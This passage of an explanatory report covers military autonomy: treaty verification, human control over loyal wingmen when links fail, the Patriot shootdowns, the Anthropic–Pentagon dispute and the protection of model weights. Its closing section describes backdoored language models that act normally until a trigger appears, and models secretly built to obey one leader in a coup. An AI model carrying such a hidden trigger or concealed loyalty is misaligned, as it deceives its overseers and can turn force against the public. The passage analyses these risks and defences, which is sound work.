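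The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did for landmines in the 1990s and cluster bombs in the 2000s. They would not need Russia's consent, but Russia, the United States and China probably would not join. The treaty would bind its members and could discourage companies from selling components, but it would not directly restrain the countries that build the most advanced loyal wingmen and uncrewed submarines.

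### Checking a rule that depends on software

Any treaty would be hard to verify because autonomy is almost invisible from outside. Inspectors can count missiles or measure a ship's hull, but a remotely operated drone and an autonomous one can be the same aircraft with different software. The YFQ-44A has already switched between two mission programs in flight. A trained policy can be small enough for a crew to install in seconds once the inspectors have left.

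Behaviour in battle is also ambiguous. A drone that keeps attacking while its link is jammed may have chosen the target, or it may be homing in on one that an operator chose earlier. Inspectors could learn more from the code, but few governments would show it to them, because it would reveal how to deceive or evade the weapon.

Arms-control researchers have proposed checking human decisions instead. Each time a weapon attacks, the system would record the target image, the time, the order and the identity of the person who gave it. A method called a hash chain would make later changes detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code, and changing even one letter produces a completely different code. For each new attack:

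new code = hash(previous code + new record)

The country keeps the records secret but regularly sends the latest code to an international body. The code reveals practically nothing about the records, especially if each record includes a long random number. Altering an old record changes every code that follows it. If someone later alleges an unlawful attack, the country can show inspectors the relevant records, and the inspectors can recalculate the codes and check whether they match those sent at the time.

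Inspectors could also examine a random sample of attack records. If a fraction *p* of the recorded attacks lacked human approval, the chance of finding at least one unapproved attack in *k* records would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. If 5% were unapproved and inspectors examined 50 records, the chance would be about 92%.

The weak point is that the records may be false or incomplete from the start. A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed a record since its code was sent. Software could enter a false approval, or a country could leave out its autonomous attacks. Comparing the records with missile stocks would help. If 100 missiles are gone and only 90 have records, the country would have to explain the other ten. But it could say that an enemy destroyed them. A one-way drone also destroys its own evidence unless it transmits the record before impact, which jamming may prevent.

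Secure chips could make false records harder to create. Such a chip signs a code that identifies the software it is running, so inspectors can tell whether a crew has replaced the approved version. The inspectors would still need to trust the chip and know what the approved software does. The weapon's owner also physically holds the chip and has plenty of time to tamper with it.

Even an accurate record proves only that a person gave an order. It cannot show whether that person had time to look at the target, or whether they approved a whole category of targets with one press of a button. A country could also refuse to open its records during a war, when other governments would most want to see them.

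These methods would work better for investigating particular incidents among countries that broadly intend to comply than for catching a country determined to cheat. A rule about hardware is easier to check than a rule about who decides to fire. Other countries can see thousands of interceptors in orbit, for example, without being able to tell whether a person or a program decides when to fire them.

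## How can people keep control when the link is slow or lost?

Once a platform loses contact, people can control it only through decisions they have already made. Before launch, they can describe its targets, limit where and for how long it may attack, and choose what it does if the link fails. A working link does not guarantee control, because a person supervising several fast machines may simply approve whatever the software recommends.

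### Seven points at which people decide

| Point | What people decide | After the link is lost |
|---|---|---|
| Design | What the software can recognise and which limits it enforces | Still applies |
| Training data | Which examples the model learns from | Still applies |
| Mission planning | Targets, routes, weapons and areas to avoid | Still applies, but goes out of date |
| Launch | Whether to send the platform, and under what orders | Still applies, but goes out of date |
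| Approval of a target | Whether to attack this particular object | Impossible, unless a person has already approved it |
| Abort | Whether to stop an attack that has begun | Impossible |
| Review afterwards | What went wrong and what to change | Possible if the platform or its records come back |

Air forces already make many decisions before take-off. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center?* describes a six-stage cycle in which US commanders set objectives, choose and rank targets, match weapons to them, issue a daily order, direct the flights and assess the results. A wingman that loses its link still has the results of the first four stages. But commanders also redirect aircraft during the fifth stage, which requires a link.

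Reviewing a mission afterward can improve the next one, though it comes too late to change an attack. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *Human-AI mission debrief enters Air Force through ARCADE* describes a tool for the CCA debriefs mentioned earlier.

On a slow link, a person can still intervene at every point on the timeline but can see less. At 10 kilobits a second, a one-megabyte photograph takes more than 13 minutes to arrive. A 20-kilobyte crop of it takes 16 seconds, and the word "yes" takes a fraction of a second. The platform would therefore probably send the crop, which might show a truck but leave out the school across the road. A truck moving at 10 metres a second would travel 160 metres before the crop arrived.

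### Authorising force in advance

A commander who expects to lose contact can approve attacks before launch. Suppose the commander sends a loyal wingman to attack mobile air-defence radars, with an order that sets five limits:

- Target type: vehicles carrying one particular model of radar.
- Area: within 10 kilometres of a chosen road junction.
- Time window: from 14:00 to 14:40.
- Number of engagements: two at most.
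- Conditions for stopping: hold fire if the camera shows people or other vehicles within 200 metres, and go home if a stop message arrives.

The link fails at 14:05. At 14:12 the wingman finds a radar that meets every condition and attacks it. At 14:25 it finds another but holds fire because a bus is 150 metres away. At 14:31 it attacks a third radar and flies home, because it has used both of its allowed engagements. The wingman is an autonomous weapon under the US directive, since nobody selected the individual radars.

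The software has followed the order exactly, but the order could not take account of three events:

- A surrender. At 14:10 the crew of the first radar announced by radio that they were giving up. They left the radar switched on, so it looked the same to the wingman.
- Civilians arriving. At 14:15 several families took shelter in a building beside the third radar, where the camera could not see them.
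- A ceasefire. At 14:20 the two governments agreed to stop fighting at 14:30. The second attack came a minute later.

Better sensors might have detected the families, but no sensor on the aircraft could have detected the ceasefire.

The time window largely determines how serious this problem is. If events that should stop an attack happen at random, once every *T* hours on average, then:

chance of at least one event after *t* hours = 1 − e^(−t/T)

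If such an event happens once every ten hours on average, the chance of at least one is about 2% after ten minutes, 6% after 40 minutes, 18% after two hours and 91% after a day. Nobody knows the true rate, and it would be far lower in an empty ocean than near a town.

A commander can also choose what the wingman does when it receives no messages. The order could lapse unless the wingman receives fresh permission every five minutes, which would have prevented the attack after the ceasefire. But an enemy could then stop the wingman from attacking by jamming the link for five minutes. If permission instead lasts until a stop message arrives, an enemy who jams the link also blocks that message.

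### What a platform can do when the link fails

| Behaviour | Control that people keep | Military cost |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | No new attacks | The mission fails, and jamming becomes an easy defence |
| Loiter and wait | No new attacks, and people may regain contact | Uses fuel and gives the enemy time to find the aircraft |
| Continue without weapons | No new attacks, but the platform may still enter a dangerous area | The force loses the platform's missiles |
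| Continue with weapons | Only the limits set before launch | It may attack the wrong target or carry out an outdated plan |

If every jammed aircraft goes home, an air force needs 1 ÷ (1 − the share jammed) flights for each completed mission. When jamming cuts the link on 60% of flights, that is 2.5 flights. Circling wastes less than going home if the link soon returns, but 20 minutes of it at 250 metres a second uses roughly as much fuel as flying another 300 kilometres.

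Continuing the mission without firing weapons suits a scout, which can record what it sees and report later. It works much less well for a missile carrier, because the group loses the use of its missiles. If a fighter has six missiles and each of its two wingmen has two, losing both links leaves the group unable to fire 40% of its missiles.

A weapon that keeps attacking after it loses its link may do so for seconds or for much longer. A Ukrainian attack drone that loses its link in the last kilometre, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, reaches its target in about 36 seconds. Horowitz, in his interview with Schneider, calls the ability to finish such an attack an absolute necessity for forces that face heavy jamming. A wingman that spends half an hour choosing its own targets relies on much older human decisions. Commanders also couldn't redirect it, as they do in a scenario imagined by CSIS,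 where they pull CCAs away from a patrol to protect a valuable aircraft hundreds of miles away.

Even the cautious options can go wrong. Air Combat Command's *RQ-4B Accident Investigation Report Released* describes a large surveillance drone that headed home on a preprogrammed route in August 2021 after a workstation on the ground locked up. A pilot failed to cut a ground connection in time, so the drone did not descend as planned and crashed in a field in North Dakota. In another accident, an MQ-9 lost its uplink three seconds after touching down and switched to its preset lost-link instructions. The U.S. Air Force put the loss at $21.5 million. Neither aircraft was choosing a target or facing an enemy. Defense Daily's *Lost Satellite Link Caused 2017 MQ-1B Mishap, Air Force Accident Report Finds* reports that a Predator drone disappeared after its crew could not restore the satellite link.

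### How many platforms can one person supervise?

If one person oversees *n* platforms and each asks for a decision every *t* seconds, then:

time for each decision ≤ t ÷ n

A pilot also has to fly and watch for threats, so the real figure is lower. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reports that past proposals ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter. The table is based on each CCA requesting a decision every two minutes.

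| CCAs per pilot | Pilot's full attention | Half the pilot's attention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120 s | 60 s |
| 3 | 40 s | 20 s |
| 4 | 30 s | 15 s |
| 8 | 15 s | 7.5 s |

If a pilot divided half their attention among eight CCAs and spent a full minute on each decision, each aircraft could request a decision only once every 16 minutes.

These averages are optimistic, because requests do not arrive evenly. If they arrive at random and each decision takes *d* seconds, the pilot is busy for a share *b* = n × d ÷ t of the time, and:

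average wait before the pilot looks at a request = b × d ÷ (2 × (1 − b))

Suppose a pilot gives four CCAs full attention and takes 24 seconds over each decision, against a budget of 30 seconds. The pilot is busy 80% of the time, and a request waits 48 seconds on average before the pilot looks at it. The answer comes after 72 seconds on average, in which time a jet can fly 18 kilometres.

Air Force generals have given different impressions of how manageable this is. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’*, Major General Joseph Kunkel said in January 2025 that one fighter could control more drones than the service had thought, with simpler autonomy. He cited tests and simulations but said the number was classified. On 1 December 2026 Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey told a conference that "we risk drowning people in the data", according to Trevithick.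 Both could be right if pilots give only a few broad orders. Public flight evidence is limited, since the F-22 pilot in October's test directed only one drone, D'Urso reported.

The easiest way to reduce the number of requests is to let the software decide more by itself. A pilot with too many wingmen may therefore come to rely on advance authorisation even when every link works.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

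The best evidence on how well people supervise automated weapons comes from the Patriot, a US air-defence system that shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq. The first was a British Tornado, on 22 March 2003. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) says that the Patriot's computer classified the descending jet as a missile that homes in on radars. The jet did not answer the Patriot's automatic request to identify itself, probably because its identification equipment had lost power. The Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

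People had made several of the mistakes long before that minute. The computer's criteria were broad enough to cover anti-radar missiles from all over the world, and the inquiry concluded that they should have been tailored to the known Iraqi threat. The Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

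A poor link also contributed. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought a fuller picture of the airspace would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

Commanders responded by keeping launchers on standby so they could take a second look before firing. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how that safeguard failed. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare them. The system was still in automatic mode, so it fired. There was no missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. Operators could still have aborted the shot in flight, and an Army board recommended reprimanding the officer because he had not done so. Hawley, an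 Army psychologist with decades of Patriot experience, thought the reprimand unfair because the crews had done what they were trained to do.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and called for more operator control. It also pointed out that real targets were rare. Patriots engaged nine enemy missiles in a month when friendly aircraft made 41,000 flights. If all 60 or so Patriot units had observed every flight, they would have had about 2.5 million chances to make a mistake, so even a one-in-a-million error rate would have produced two or three mistakes. No unit could see every flight, so the real number of chances was lower, but with so many friendly flights, even a system that is nearly always right can kill friendly pilots.

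Long use of automation can also weaken the skills a supervisor needs. According to an Army briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking other aircraft had "atrophied". Hawley argues that people are very poor at watching a reliable machine for hours and then stepping in at the right moment. He adds that officials have sometimes counted little more than "a warm body" at the controls as human control. The Army has since changed its training and added checks, but Hawley wrote in 2017 that similar mistakes still happened in tests.

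### Experiments on trust in automation

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested it with 9,000 adults in nine countries. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly or fully obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, said to come from a human analyst or an AI, that was randomly right or wrong, and could change their answer.

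Participants changed their answers 23% of the time. When the advice came from AI, the predicted rate was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Some familiarity with AI may therefore be riskier than none. But changing an answer was not always a mistake, because the advice was sometimes right. The participants were also members of the public with nothing at stake, and they gave their own answer before seeing the advice. A pilot may see the software's label first, which could have a stronger influence.

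A smaller experiment came much closer to a loyal-wingman mission. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) put 28 people, half of them military pilots, in an F-16 simulator with four CCAs. In each of four missions they had to tell real air-defence radars from decoys, using a tablet that showed a confidence score for each of five objects. They could also check the readings from individual drones. The researchers, who work for the training company CAE, made some of the scores misleading.

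Participants followed bad advice less often than good advice, but they still identified fewer objects correctly when the advice was bad. First impressions strongly affected trust. In one mission the first three recommendations were good and the last two bad, and participants reported about as much trust as in the mission where all five were good. They also learned after each decision whether they had been right, which a pilot in combat often would not. Adding a second task, avoiding hostile boats, had little clear effect, though the researchers suspect it was too easy.

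People can also trust a machine too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found in an online fact-checking experiment that people gave AI predictions too little weight overall, but made less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and send people the rest. On a weapon, that policy would leave the confident errors described earlier without human review.

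### Is control before launch enough?

Horowitz worries more about generals who trust AI too much than about killer drones. He told Schneider that troops have procedures, training and incentives that guard against misuse, and that these do not necessarily apply to the people at the top. A command dashboard that combines intelligence and recommends a course of action could mislead a general about a whole campaign, while one faulty drone does limited damage. The argument about scale is good, but the Patriot shootdowns weaken the claim about troops, because the crews' training taught them to trust the machine. The two dangers can also combine if a commander relies on wrong information from a dashboard to write an advance order that nobody can later withdraw.

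Critics of advance authorisation argue that people do not control a weapon they can no longer stop. The supervision condition in the Red Cross proposal reflects this view. Schwencke (2026), in *For the U.S., the autonomous battlefield must have a tether*, also favours keeping a human on the loop, and says the reasons are not only normative.

Horowitz replies that nobody controls older radar-homing missiles after launch either. The comparison is fair for a short flight towards a radar that a pilot has picked out, but much weaker for a wingman that searches for 40 minutes. If one relevant event occurs every ten hours, as assumed earlier, the chance of an important change is about 0.3% during a two-minute missile flight and 6% during the wingman's search. Control before launch can therefore be adequate for a narrow, brief attack but inadequate for a long search with the same weapon.

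Requiring live human approval also carries risks. After the second Patriot shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly to get permission, so the rule effectively took Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more missiles for the batteries to stop, so nobody knows how much damage the delay would have allowed.

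## Who controls the model once it is on board?

Whoever holds the platform largely controls the model on it. A company that runs a model in its own data centre can block requests, keep records and cut off a customer, but it loses those powers once the customer has the weights on a separate computer. The company still has some influence through the way it trained the model and its contract with the customer, but it cannot enforce the contract by technical means. An enemy who captures the platform may also get a copy of the model.

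### What the maker can still do

When a user sends a request to a model in its maker's data centre, the maker's software usually handles every step. A classifier, often a small model itself, checks the request for forbidden uses. The main model writes an answer, which another classifier may check. The maker can record the request and the answer and search the records for misuse. It can also replace the model overnight or close the user's account.

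| Power | Maker's data centre | Customer's data centre | Platform out of contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train the model to refuse some requests | Yes | Before delivery | Before delivery |
| Filter requests and answers | Yes | Only if the customer lets the maker run the filter | No, though a filter installed earlier may keep working |
| Read the records | Yes | Only if the customer shares them | Not until the platform returns, and only if the customer shares them |
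| Replace the model | At any time | When the customer installs a new version | No |
| Withdraw service | At once | Can refuse new versions, but the old one keeps running | No |

The Pentagon's use of Claude shows that a maker can lose much of its control over a model before the model is installed in a weapon. From March 2025 the department used Claude Gov, a version Anthropic made for national security work, through other companies' platforms. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out undisputed evidence that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, and could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model it had delivered. A monitor gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block anything. Control therefore depends on who runs the computer, even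 when the model is in a data centre rather than an aircraft.

A model keeps the refusals it learned in training wherever it runs, because they are in its weights. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with its partners to fix this. Nobody could make such a fix on a drone that had lost its communications link, so an armed force has good reason to find out what a model refuses before installing it.

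### The dispute over Anthropic's two limits

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Its CEO, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for either.

Defense Secretary Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026 and gave the company three days to agree. Hegseth said that if it refused, the Pentagon would either name it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because one implies that the company is a danger to national security and the other that it is essential.

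Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. On 4 March Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, was still emailing Amodei draft contract wording, with the comment "I think we are very close here".

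In the memo that justified the designation, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. This was the Pentagon's weakest argument, since Anthropic had no access to the delivered models. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

The Pentagon's argument about authority is stronger. Elected governments decide how to fight, and a supplier's limit can be unclear when there is no time to ask about it. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had told the department in December 2025 to call them in real time if it wanted an exception. A missile's boost phase lasts two or three minutes, which is too short to make that call.

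Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), media reports identified the operation as the January one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Amodei told the department that Anthropic did not object to that use.

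The argument about authority is a good reason to buy a different model but a much weaker reason to punish the company, especially as Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers.

### OpenAI's cloud-only contract

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which allows use for "all lawful purposes". OpenAI says it will run the models only in the cloud, keep control of its safety filters, and involve security-cleared staff. It says it will not put models on edge devices, where someone might use them for autonomous lethal weapons.

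The clause on weapons bars the Pentagon from using the system to direct autonomous weapons independently "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Directive 3000.09 does not require a person to approve each attack, so the clause forbids little that the directive allows. OpenAI says the contract refers to laws and policies as they stood at signing, so a later, looser policy would not loosen the contract. But in the published wording, only a sentence about testing gives the directive's date. This could matter because Trump has since ordered a new version of the directive.

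OpenAI's practical protection therefore comes mainly from running the model itself. It can update its filters and, if the Pentagon breaks the terms, end the contract, which would stop the service. However, Transformer quotes a source of The Verge, a technology news site, who said that a filter could not confirm whether a person had reviewed a decision to attack. A message may state that an officer approved the strike, but the filter cannot check this. The same source said that OpenAI's filters would not be allowed to block an action that the government considered legal.

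### Do fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment?

OpenAI argues that its models could not power fully autonomous weapons because this "would require edge deployment". Anthropic had rejected a similar compromise during its own talks, according to a source familiar with them whose account in The Atlantic was summarised by Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site. Anthropic reportedly reasoned that the divide between cloud and edge is "less a wall and more of a gradient", since battlefield networks can connect drones to distant data centres, and armed forces will want the best connection they can get. The Pentagon is also trying to move its cloud computing closer to the fighting. The portable data centre on the *Cooperstown*, described earlier, already falls between cloud and edge.

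Three cases show where each company is right.

A drone could send pictures over a live link to a large model in a data centre, which could select a truck as a target and order the drone to attack. A one-megabyte picture takes 0.8 seconds to arrive over a 10-megabit-per-second link. Even with a satellite delay and a few seconds of computing, that is fast enough to attack a parked truck. Because no person selected the target, this is an autonomous weapon under the US definition, wherever the model runs. OpenAI's claim is wrong by that definition in this case, although jamming would stop the attack. The pictures and orders would at least pass through the filters of the model's maker, which could also cut off the service.

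Suppose a cloud model reads intelligence reports the evening before an attack and produces a list of 40 targets. Software loads the coordinates into 40 missiles, which need only simple guidance to reach them. The attack can then go ahead even if the link to the model fails. If an officer examines and selects each target, the missiles are semi-autonomous. But if the officer has ten minutes for the whole list, or 15 seconds per target, the model has in effect made most of the decisions. Anthropic's argument is strongest in this case, because keeping the model in the cloud does not prevent any of this, and the maker may see only what looks like ordinary intelligence analysis.

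Finally, a wingman might carry the large model itself and keep choosing targets after losing contact. OpenAI's clause rules this out for OpenAI's models, and the company's claim about edge deployment is correct for this kind of weapon. One possible gap is that a contractor could use the cloud model's answers to train a smaller model and install that instead, a form of the distillation described earlier. The published contract wording does not mention this.

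A cloud-only rule is therefore a useful safeguard against one kind of autonomous weapon, and it lets the maker keep records and switch the model off, but it does not prevent autonomous killing in general.

### Agreements with other companies

The Pentagon soon had many other suppliers. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* reports agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The agreements allow the companies' AI to run on two classes of secret network "for lawful operational use". The Pentagon would not tell DefenseScoop which companies were already fully authorised to do so. The agreements concern data centres, so they are not evidence that any of the companies' models run on a weapon.

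Michael said that relying on one supplier had been irresponsible, and that the department now wanted both proprietary and open models. Using several suppliers is sensible regardless of the dispute, since any company can fall behind, fail or change its terms. It also weakens each supplier's bargaining position, because a company that insists on a limit now knows that seven others have accepted broad terms.

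Michael said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved off Anthropic's models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Maven, a system for analysing intelligence and planning operations, had moved months earlier. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. The switch took about seven months for software in data centres that engineers could reach. Replacing a model on hundreds of aircraft and submarines might take longer, because testers would have to repeat much of their work for each type.

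### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the Pentagon had issued it under two laws. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims. The law in that case covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a military system, and the judge found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. She also ruled that the government had illegally punished the company for its public criticism. The Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

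On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, ruled two to one for the Pentagon under a broader law from 2018. The majority held that a supplier can "manipulate" a product under that law without any bad motive. Anthropic had pointed out that it has no remote off switch. The judges replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour in each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use systems that stay "trapped in amber".

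The two rulings are compatible on the technical facts. The California judge described a model that Anthropic had already delivered, while the majority in Washington was concerned with the next one. Both points would apply to a weapon. A maker could not switch off a wingman in flight, but an air force that needed the model to recognise newly camouflaged vehicles would have to ask the maker to update it or retrain it without the maker's help.

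Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was aimed at deceptive sabotage, not at a company that openly enforces its terms. According to Bot Mutiny, she warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label. Her warning is persuasive because, under the majority's reading, almost any supplier that trains a model to refuse something could count as a risk.

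On 13 October, Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case (Reuters, *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon’s security risk branding*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse argues that the full court will probably rehear it, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). Unless the full court rehears the case or the Supreme Court intervenes, Anthropic stays excluded from the department's supply chain under the 2018 law, despite its victory in California.

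### Open-weight models

These arguments about suppliers matter little if an armed force can download a capable model. The maker of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone can copy them to a computer that never connects to the internet. The licence may forbid military use, but the maker cannot see a breach or recall the files. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's armed forces had adapted Meta's Llama model for military work, although Meta's terms prohibited it. Meta then opened Llama to US defence agencies and their contractors.

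Adapting such a model is far cheaper than building one. Engineers collect examples of the task, such as radio messages paired with correct summaries, and continue training on them. As a rule of thumb:

operations needed = 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁷ operations. One data-centre accelerator doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would finish in about 25 minutes. Collecting good examples and testing the result would take much longer.

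Engineers can also leave the original weights alone and train a small correction. If **W** is one of the model's grids of weights, they use:

new weights = **W** + **B** × **A**

**B** is tall and thin, and **A** is short and wide. A 4,096 by 4,096 grid has about 16.8 million weights. If **B** has 16 columns and **A** has 16 rows, together they contain only about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% as many. An air force could keep one base model on an aircraft and load a different small correction for each mission.

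Further training can also remove a model's refusals, sometimes by accident, so a maker who publishes weights cannot count on any limit surviving. The maker's lack of control is an advantage for an armed force, because no foreign company or unwilling supplier can interfere. But the force must do all the work of finding faults itself, and it may know little about the original model's training data.

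Model makers have the least influence over the models most likely to end up on weapons, because a platform's hardware usually limits the model to a size at which good open-weight models already exist. The big companies still matter for planning and intelligence work in data centres, because the best closed models are still some months ahead of open-weight ones.

### Craft that fell into the wrong hands

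Uncrewed craft go where commanders would hesitate to send people, so some of them end up with the enemy.

- In December 2011 Iran displayed a nearly intact RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone that had been flying from Afghanistan. Iran said that its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while US officials blamed a malfunction. Iran later showed aircraft that closely resembled it.
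- In December 2016 a Chinese navy crew picked up a US underwater glider off the Philippines while an American survey ship was trying to recover it. The glider was collecting ocean data with commercial equipment. China returned it five days later.
- In October 2024 a Russian fighter shot down a Russian S-70, a large stealth drone meant to fly alongside crewed jets, apparently after its operators lost control of it. The wreckage fell on territory that Ukraine held, and Ukrainian specialists examined it.

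Nobody has reported that any of the three carried a large trained model, so they show that platforms get captured but not that weights have leaked this way. The S-70 is the closest match to today's loyal wingmen. Russia destroyed it in the air, but its enemy still recovered the wreckage. If the glider had held valuable weights, returning it after five days would not have protected them, since that is ample time to copy a file.

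A fleet multiplies the risk because every aircraft usually carries the same weights. If each flight has a 1% chance of giving an enemy a readable copy, the chance of at least one leak in a hundred flights is 63%. Protective measures that work in 19 of 20 captures would cut that chance to about 5%.

### What weights reveal

A captor with a working copy of a target detector can test it in private as often as it likes. It can photograph its own vehicles under different camouflage nets and paints to see which nets and paints fool the detector. It can also calculate which changes to an image lower the detector's confidence most, which is much harder without the weights. Retraining the detector would help, but the new version might share some of the old one's weaknesses.

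The captor may also learn from the model's list of labels. If two variants of a radar have separate labels, for example, the opponent can tell them apart. Large models sometimes memorise passages of their training text, so one trained on secret reports might reproduce parts of them.

A manoeuvring policy is harder to read, since a captor cannot see any tactic in its roughly 93,000 numbers. But the captor could run it in a simulator and practise against it. The ordinary files stored with the model might be even more useful, since they could include the height at which the aircraft flies home, how long it waits after losing its link, and the limits on its current mission.

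### Encryption and erasure

The basic protection is to encrypt the weights, which makes them useless without a key. A common method uses a 256-bit key, and no computer could try all the possibilities. But the aircraft has to decrypt the weights to use them, so the key has to be on board too.

Designers can store the key in a security chip that releases it only if the computer is running approved software. They can also load the key before take-off into memory that loses its contents when the power fails. If the aircraft then landed or crashed and lost power, it would hold only the encrypted file. Sending the key by radio during the flight would be safer against capture, but the model would not start if an enemy jammed the link.

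Overwriting a 50-gigabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second takes 25 seconds, while erasing its 32-byte encryption key takes a tiny fraction of a second and has almost the same effect. Deciding when to do so is harder. An aircraft whose link has failed is the most likely to be lost, but an operator cannot send it the order to erase the key. If the computer erases the key whenever the link fails, the aircraft loses its model when it most needs it. A better trigger might combine several signs, such as an unplanned landing, an opened case, and no valid message for an hour, though a damaged sensor could still prevent erasure or cause it by mistake.

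These measures also cost money. They make sense for a wingman or a submarine, but the maker of a cheap attack drone may decide to leave valuable models off it. Most such drones destroy themselves, though some fail to explode.

### Tampering and hidden instructions

An enemy, or someone on the same side, might change a model instead of stealing it. Digital signatures make this difficult. The office that approves a model uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, the short code described earlier. Before loading the model, the aircraft's computer checks the hash and the signature and rejects the file if anyone has changed even one weight.

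A signature proves only that the file is the one the office approved. Someone could already have planted a hidden instruction during training, so that the model behaves normally until it encounters a particular phrase, date or image. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic deliberately built language models with such instructions. The models wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security flaws when it was 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. There is no public case of a hidden instruction in a fielded weapon.

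Ordinary testing is poor at finding an instruction hidden in a model, because whoever planted it can choose a rare trigger that may never appear in the trials. Checking the training data, comparing models from separate teams and looking inside the network for unusual patterns can all help, but no method yet guarantees that a model is free of hidden instructions. With an open-weight model, a buyer can inspect every weight but may not know who chose the training data.

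In the worst case, a small group could use military AI to seize power. Coups have usually needed many soldiers to cooperate, and some have failed because soldiers refused. Researchers at Forethought, a research group in Oxford, argued in 2025 that machines could remove this obstacle. Drones and uncrewed ships might be secretly built to serve one person, or might obey whoever holds the right codes. If the models obeyed every order from a government leader, that leader would not need to tamper with them.

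Today's small detectors and manoeuvring policies are probably too simple to encode a loyalty. A hidden instruction could still make one of them ignore certain vehicles, for instance. The broader danger would grow if large models across much of an armed force took over decisions that officers make now.

The argument about who should set limits is also more complicated when the maker has no access to a delivered model. The maker cannot sabotage the model remotely, which should reassure the Pentagon, but it also cannot notice or stop illegal use. An "all lawful purposes" standard would, on paper, forbid a coup, but a model on a drone cannot reliably determine whether an order is lawful, and the people giving the order may also decide what the law means.

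One defence is to prevent any single office from changing the models alone. An update could require signatures from three of five separate offices. If each office had a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of the others, the chance that at least three were compromised would be about 0.1%. That calculation fails if one person can give orders to all five, so some signatures would have to come from outside that chain of command, such as from inspectors who answer to Congress. Using models from different makers on different platforms would also help, because a hidden instruction in one maker's model could not then affect the whole force.
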